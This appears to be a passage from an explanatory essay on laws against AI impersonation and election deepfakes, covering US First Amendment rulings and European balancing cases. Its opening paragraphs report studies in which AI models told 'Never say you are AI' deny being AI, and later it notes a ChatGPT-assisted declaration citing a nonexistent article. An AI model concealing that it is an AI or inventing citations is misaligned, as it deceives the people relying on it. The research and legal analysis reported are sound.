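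*RealityTest* found the same weakness in a wider range of models. When asked directly, the 17 text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, and the six speech models between 10% and 57%. The researchers then told the best performers, "Never say you are AI," and disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Newer models may do better, but companies would have to train them to resist an instruction that also has innocent uses, such as writing a character in a game.

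Even a perfectly truthful model wouldn't help people who never ask. In one study, 784 people were given imaginary conversations and asked what they would say to find out whether the other party was human. Only 31% of the responses asked directly. If a model disclosed that it was an AI in reply to 92% of direct questions and never otherwise, it would disclose in about 28% of such conversations. The share would probably be lower in ordinary life, where nobody prompts people to be suspicious. People were also less direct in dating scenarios, perhaps because the question could offend a real match. A ban on false claims is therefore a poor substitute for a duty to disclose without being asked.

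The best reply to the critics is to make providers responsible as well. Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to admit to being AI when asked, regardless of customers' instructions, or to add filters that detect such questions and correct false answers. This seems achievable to some extent, because OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed only 13% of the time in *RealityTest* but the later GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time. A scammer using a commercial model would then need to bypass the safeguard or switch to another model.

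Dennett wanted companies to be liable for any misuse of their products, and even of products built with them. A company that released a general language model could then have to pay for a fraud committed by a customer's customer. Tennessee's ELVIS Act offers a narrower precedent. According to Orrick's summary, it lets people sue those who distribute a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission. A similar rule could cover companies that sell ready-made bots for romance scams. For general models, the law could ask whether the provider took reasonable precautions, as Washington does with AI companions.

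This solution would do little about open models. Anyone who downloads one can retrain it to claim to be human and run it where no provider can intervene. Legislators could still hold developers liable, but that would discourage developers from releasing open models for legitimate uses. A ban would most affect companies and campaigns with a reputation to lose, which are also the easiest to regulate through a disclosure duty.

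### A graded approach

Bukingolts recommends "targeted mitigation strategies, rather than prohibition" for AI that imitates particular people. If a user asks for such an imitation, the system could check for consent, issue a warning, require several confirmations, refer the user to a human source or limit high-risk uses. Its response would become stricter as the danger grew.

The European Commission's guidelines already apply a similar idea to passing as human by calling for repeated reminders only in riskier settings. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* sets its strictest condition for systems that claim to have a self. It would allow such systems only in special cases, such as to save a life, and only after an extensive conversation with the user about the risks of consenting.

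Bukingolts concedes that people can evade such checks by disguising their requests or moving to a platform with fewer restrictions. A graded rule also requires someone to decide how risky each use is. If companies decide for themselves, a lender has an incentive to describe its sales agent as customer service.

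## When do free speech rules allow a ban instead of a label?

In the United States, any rule against AI impersonation has to comply with the First Amendment, which protects much false speech. Bans on fraud are allowed because they punish lies told to get money or property. But since August 2025, federal judges have ruled against bans on election deepfakes in California, Hawaii and Montana, and the Hawaii law failed even though it allowed anyone to publish a deepfake with a label. European courts have more freedom to uphold a ban because they weigh free expression against other rights.

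### Why American courts tend to prefer disclosure

American courts first ask whether a law depends on what people say. A ban on deepfakes of candidates does, unlike a ban on loudspeakers after midnight, so it faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. If a measure that restricts less speech would work as well, the government must use it instead. A label leaves the speaker free to publish, so it looks like the obvious alternative to a ban.

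A law that punishes lies can still face this test. Xavier Alvarez, a California water board member, falsely said at a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. Lying about receiving the medal was then a federal crime, but the Supreme Court struck down the law in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Four justices applied a very demanding test and pointed out that the government could instead publish a database of real recipients. Two others applied a milder test but also thought a narrower law could achieve the government's goal.

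*Alvarez* leaves room to ban some impersonation. The justices accepted laws against fraud and against posing as a government official. Justice Breyer observed that impersonation laws may require proof that someone was deceived into doing what they wouldn't otherwise have done. Using a cloned voice to trick a grandmother into sending bail money easily fits that description. A fake campaign video is a harder case because, although it may change votes, nobody can identify which voters it swayed.

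The Supreme Court compared a ban with a disclosure duty in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised for women injured by a contraceptive device. His advertisement included a drawing of the device and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Court held that Ohio couldn't punish him for the drawing but could make him add that losing clients might still have to pay court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require an advertisement to include purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

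A law requiring the sleep supplement company to disclose its cloned voice should pass this lighter test. The state could also ban the unlabelled ad, since the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. But *Zauderer* applies to commercial speech, so it doesn't cover a campaign video. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court upheld a requirement that political ads show on screen who paid for them, and described disclosure as less restrictive than broader limits on speech. States hoped judges would treat AI labels the same way.

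### California's two laws

The leading case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign ad with an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice and labelled it as parody. Elon Musk then shared it without the label. According to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, Governor Gavin Newsom called Musk's post misleading and signed a bill to outlaw such videos.

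That law, AB 2839, banned altered election recordings that a reasonable person would take for authentic, if they were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. Anyone who received one could sue. Satirists could publish such recordings, but only with a prescribed label. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025).

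Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in honest elections and that deepfakes threaten it. The state had cited the fake Biden robocalls. But he found that AB 2839 reached far beyond the lies a state may punish. Fraud requires someone to rely on the lie and be injured, and the law required neither. It was also one-sided, because it punished fakes that made a candidate look bad but not fakes that made a candidate look good.

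Mendez then listed narrower options. California could use its existing defamation and privacy laws, limit the ban to falsehoods about when and where to vote, let only injured candidates sue, or pay for education about AI. The state had to show that these options would fail, not just that a ban was easier. Its expert argued that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for corrections. The plaintiffs' expert replied that crowdsourced fact-checks such as X's Community Notes already work at scale, and Mendez found that the state had no substantial evidence otherwise.

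The labeling requirement also failed in court. Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California's Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional* quotes the rule, which required the notice to stay on screen for the whole video in letters at least as large as any others in it. Mendez noted that a disclaimer that size would often fill the screen, and wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". California asked for the more lenient test that courts use for campaign finance notices, but Mendez applied strict scrutiny, relying on an appeals court decision that even a pure transparency rule must meet that standard if it compels non-commercial speech.

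Viewers can easily miss a label as faint as the one on the Talarico ad, but a law requiring a label prominent enough for everyone to notice may be unconstitutional. Mendez cited an appeals court decision against a required notice that would have taken up a fifth of a commercial advertisement, and commercial advertising has less protection than political satire.

California suggested deleting the font rule and keeping the rest. Mendez refused, because the law would then have required labels on satire but not on fakes meant to deceive. His ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a state could require a modest label on every realistic election deepfake, though his reasoning suggests such a rule would also face strict scrutiny. The injunction protects only the people who sued.

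Under California's other law, AB 2655, large platforms had to act on takedown requests from anyone, unless the content carried the required label (Goldman, 2024, *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law*). The same court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) blocked the law because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act overrides it, without relying on the First Amendment. Section 230 shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, but it doesn't protect a campaign that makes its own deepfake, and Congress could amend it at any time. The ruling therefore shows little about whether a ban on making deepfakes is constitutional.

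California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. X's law firm, Cahill (2026), filed its brief in March, and the appeal still appears to be pending.

### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

Hawaii's Act 191 came much closer to a disclosure duty, because it let anyone publish an election deepfake that carried a disclaimer. The disclaimer had to last for the whole video and match the size of its largest text, as in California, and anyone who altered an existing recording also had to cite the original (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026).

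Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii (2026) struck the law down in January. She too treated the disclaimer as compelled political speech and applied strict scrutiny. The law's broad reach counted against it; the state's lawyers conceded that it covered a private message seen by one person.

In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled against Montana and for a political action committee accused of breaking the state's new law on election deepfakes, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

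Minnesota's ban, which is still in force, makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake of someone without their consent shortly before an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The statute makes no exception for labelled deepfakes, but a label may still work as a defence. Kohls challenged this law too, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the Eighth Circuit's February 2026 decision that Kohls had no standing to sue. The court held that a video labelled as parody isn't a deepfake under the statute, because reasonable people wouldn't take it for a statement of fact.

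His lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" appeared in the video's title and not in the video itself. They read the ban as depending only on how realistic the recording is. The court declined to rehear the case, and its interpretation makes Minnesota's ban look more like a disclosure duty, at least for satire. Labeling a serious attack ad "AI-generated" might not help as much, since the label doesn't tell viewers that the accusation is a joke.

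The second plaintiff, state representative Mary Franson, had shared Musk's unlabelled version, which the law arguably does forbid. She lost because she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for. The court didn't decide whether the ban is constitutional.

X has also challenged Minnesota's deepfake law. A judge dismissed its Section 230 claim without ruling on the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state has since asked the court to dismiss the amended case, arguing that X faces no credible threat of prosecution.

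Two other orders suggest Minnesota can't count on winning. In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit exempted one conservative group from a separate state law on election misinformation, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026). In October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the state's ban on AI-generated fake nudes, which xAI had challenged, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

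| Law | Does a label make the deepfake lawful? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Only for some speakers, including satirists | Unconstitutional; injunction covers the plaintiffs |
| California AB 2655 | Platforms needn't remove labelled content | Blocked under Section 230; on appeal |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Yes | Unconstitutional; state can't enforce it |
| Minnesota's election deepfake law | Not by its text, but a parody label took one video outside it | In force; constitutionality undecided |

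### What a ban can do to lawful speech

Dawn O'Brien, one of the plaintiffs in Hawaii, wanted to post an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing the state's Democratic governor. She told the court that she would stay silent rather than risk prosecution. Nobody had threatened to prosecute her, but the state never promised not to. A satirist without a lawyer may well stay silent too, without the public ever knowing.

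Vague wording makes such caution more likely. Mendez imagined a fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might please her supporters and repel everyone else, so its maker can't know whether it will harm her chances. When Mendez asked California's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris parody that had prompted the litigation, the lawyer took no position.

Park also worried about selective enforcement. A candidate won't sue over a deepfake that helps her, so a law that looks neutral will in practice punish criticism. Prosecutors have political loyalties too. The stakes are unusually high in Minnesota, where a state or local candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office, so a prosecution could undo an election.

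If the law makes platforms responsible, there is a further risk that they may remove too much. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, told the Ninth Circuit that takedown duties have this effect because malicious deepfakes are hard to tell from satire. Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), which represents the video platform Rumble, made the same argument about AB 2655. Both have an interest in winning, but takedown duties do give platforms a reason to remove too much, as do the takedown rules in the NO FAKES Act.

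Careful drafting can reduce some of these dangers. Rothman suggests that legislators may require an intent to deceive because they fear that punishing careless speech would violate the First Amendment. Texas's requirement of an intent to deceive protects political satire better than Minnesota's requirement of an intent to injure a candidate, because most satire is meant to injure a candidate but very little is meant to deceive.

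### Could evidence about labels save a ban?

A state might defend a ban by proving that the alternatives don't work. It has some evidence from the experiments on reputation, in which many viewers still thought John Carter guilty after a warning, and a fact-check didn't restore the standing of Nancy Pelosi or Sybrand Buma.

The judges in California and Hawaii heard a more general version of this argument, about whether corrections and education could counter deepfakes rather than how much damage remains after a label. After hearing from experts who disagreed, Park found that corrections "appear" to be a viable alternative. She also accepted media education as an alternative, because the state's own expert agreed that it would help and objected mainly to the cost. The media literacy warning in the Pelosi and Buma experiment did little, but a short warning isn't a fair test of a long educational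 campaign.

Minnesota submitted a declaration in which Jeff Hancock, a professor who studies deception, concluded that free speech couldn't counteract deepfakes. Hancock had used ChatGPT, and the declaration cited a journal article that didn't exist, so the district court excluded the declaration.

Better evidence might still not justify a ban. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the measured effects were small and no different from those of other media. The plaintiffs' expert in the Hawaii case similarly argued that written misinformation sticks in people's minds as much as a deepfake does. The Irish experiment that compared homemade deepfakes with plain text supports that view.

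A state would also need to show that voters still believe something false. Courts accept that a state may protect voters from confusion. But if viewers know that a speech is fake and like the politician less anyway, the state would be suppressing the video because it persuades people. Carter's case is therefore more useful to legislators than Pelosi's.

A more promising argument for a ban is that corrections can come too late. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomes Park's reliance on corrections and traces the idea to *Whitney v. California* (1927), which recommends more speech "if there be time to expose through discussion the falsehood". A fake confession released just before an election leaves no such time. A ban confined to the last few days of a campaign would be much easier to defend than Hawaii's law, which applied from February until the general election. It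 would also fit the finding that most of the damage to Pelosi and Buma faded within a week.

If a legislature proves that labels don't protect voters, it could also make label requirements harder to justify.

### Chatbots and compelled notices

Courts have said much less about chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a companion chatbot's output is speech. If other judges agree, states will have more freedom to regulate chatbot output. If they treat the output as speech, New York's ban on unsafe features for minors could face strict scrutiny, because it forbids particular statements, such as a chatbot's claim to feel emotions.

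A law requiring a notice on a sales chatbot should be constitutional under *Zauderer*, because "You are talking to AI" is a plain fact about the service and takes a second to read. A bot that argues about elections is a harder case, because its operator isn't selling anything. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous pamphlets, and an operator might claim a similar right. The reply is that the operator can stay anonymous, since the notice only reveals that the speaker is an AI. Companion chatbots fall in between, because the app is a product but a reminder every three hours interrupts a private conversation rather than an advertisement.

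The closest ruling so far is on a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block the law, and xAI has appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A win for California would help defend notices that tell people about an AI product, but not necessarily labels on political videos.

### The European balance

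The European Convention on Human Rights protects both freedom of expression and private life, which includes a person's image and reputation. Neither right automatically prevails. In *Axel Springer v. Germany* and *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (both 2012), the European Court of Human Rights listed factors for national courts to weigh, including whether the publication contributes to a debate of public interest, how well known the person is, and the consequences of publication.

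The European court also requires less proof that a milder rule would not work. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), it voted nine to eight to uphold a British ban on political advertising on television and radio. The majority asked whether Parliament had struck a reasonable balance, not whether a less restrictive rule was available. An American court would almost certainly have overturned the ban.

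In 2005 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a forerunner of the deepfake. A business magazine had mocked Ron Sommer, the head of Deutsche Telekom, with a montage that put his head, slightly stretched, on another man's body. The court sided with Sommer over the stretching because readers could see that the scene was satire but couldn't know that the magazine had altered his face. A clear notice about the alteration would have answered that objection.

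In an earlier case, in 1987, the same German court upheld the conviction of a cartoonist who had drawn the Bavarian premier, Franz Josef Strauß, as a copulating pig. The court held that the drawing attacked Strauß's dignity as a human being, and that artistic freedom doesn't extend that far. A notice wouldn't have helped, because nobody mistook the drawing for a photograph. A year later, in *Falwell*, the US Supreme Court protected a parody that was at least as degrading.

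Balancing doesn't always favour the person shown. After a politician complained, Austrian courts banned the exhibition of a painting that combined photographs of public figures' faces with painted naked bodies in sexual poses. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the European court found, by four votes to three, that the ban violated free expression, because the painting was obviously satirical and didn't claim to show real events. The court would probably be less sympathetic to a lifelike sexual deepfake.
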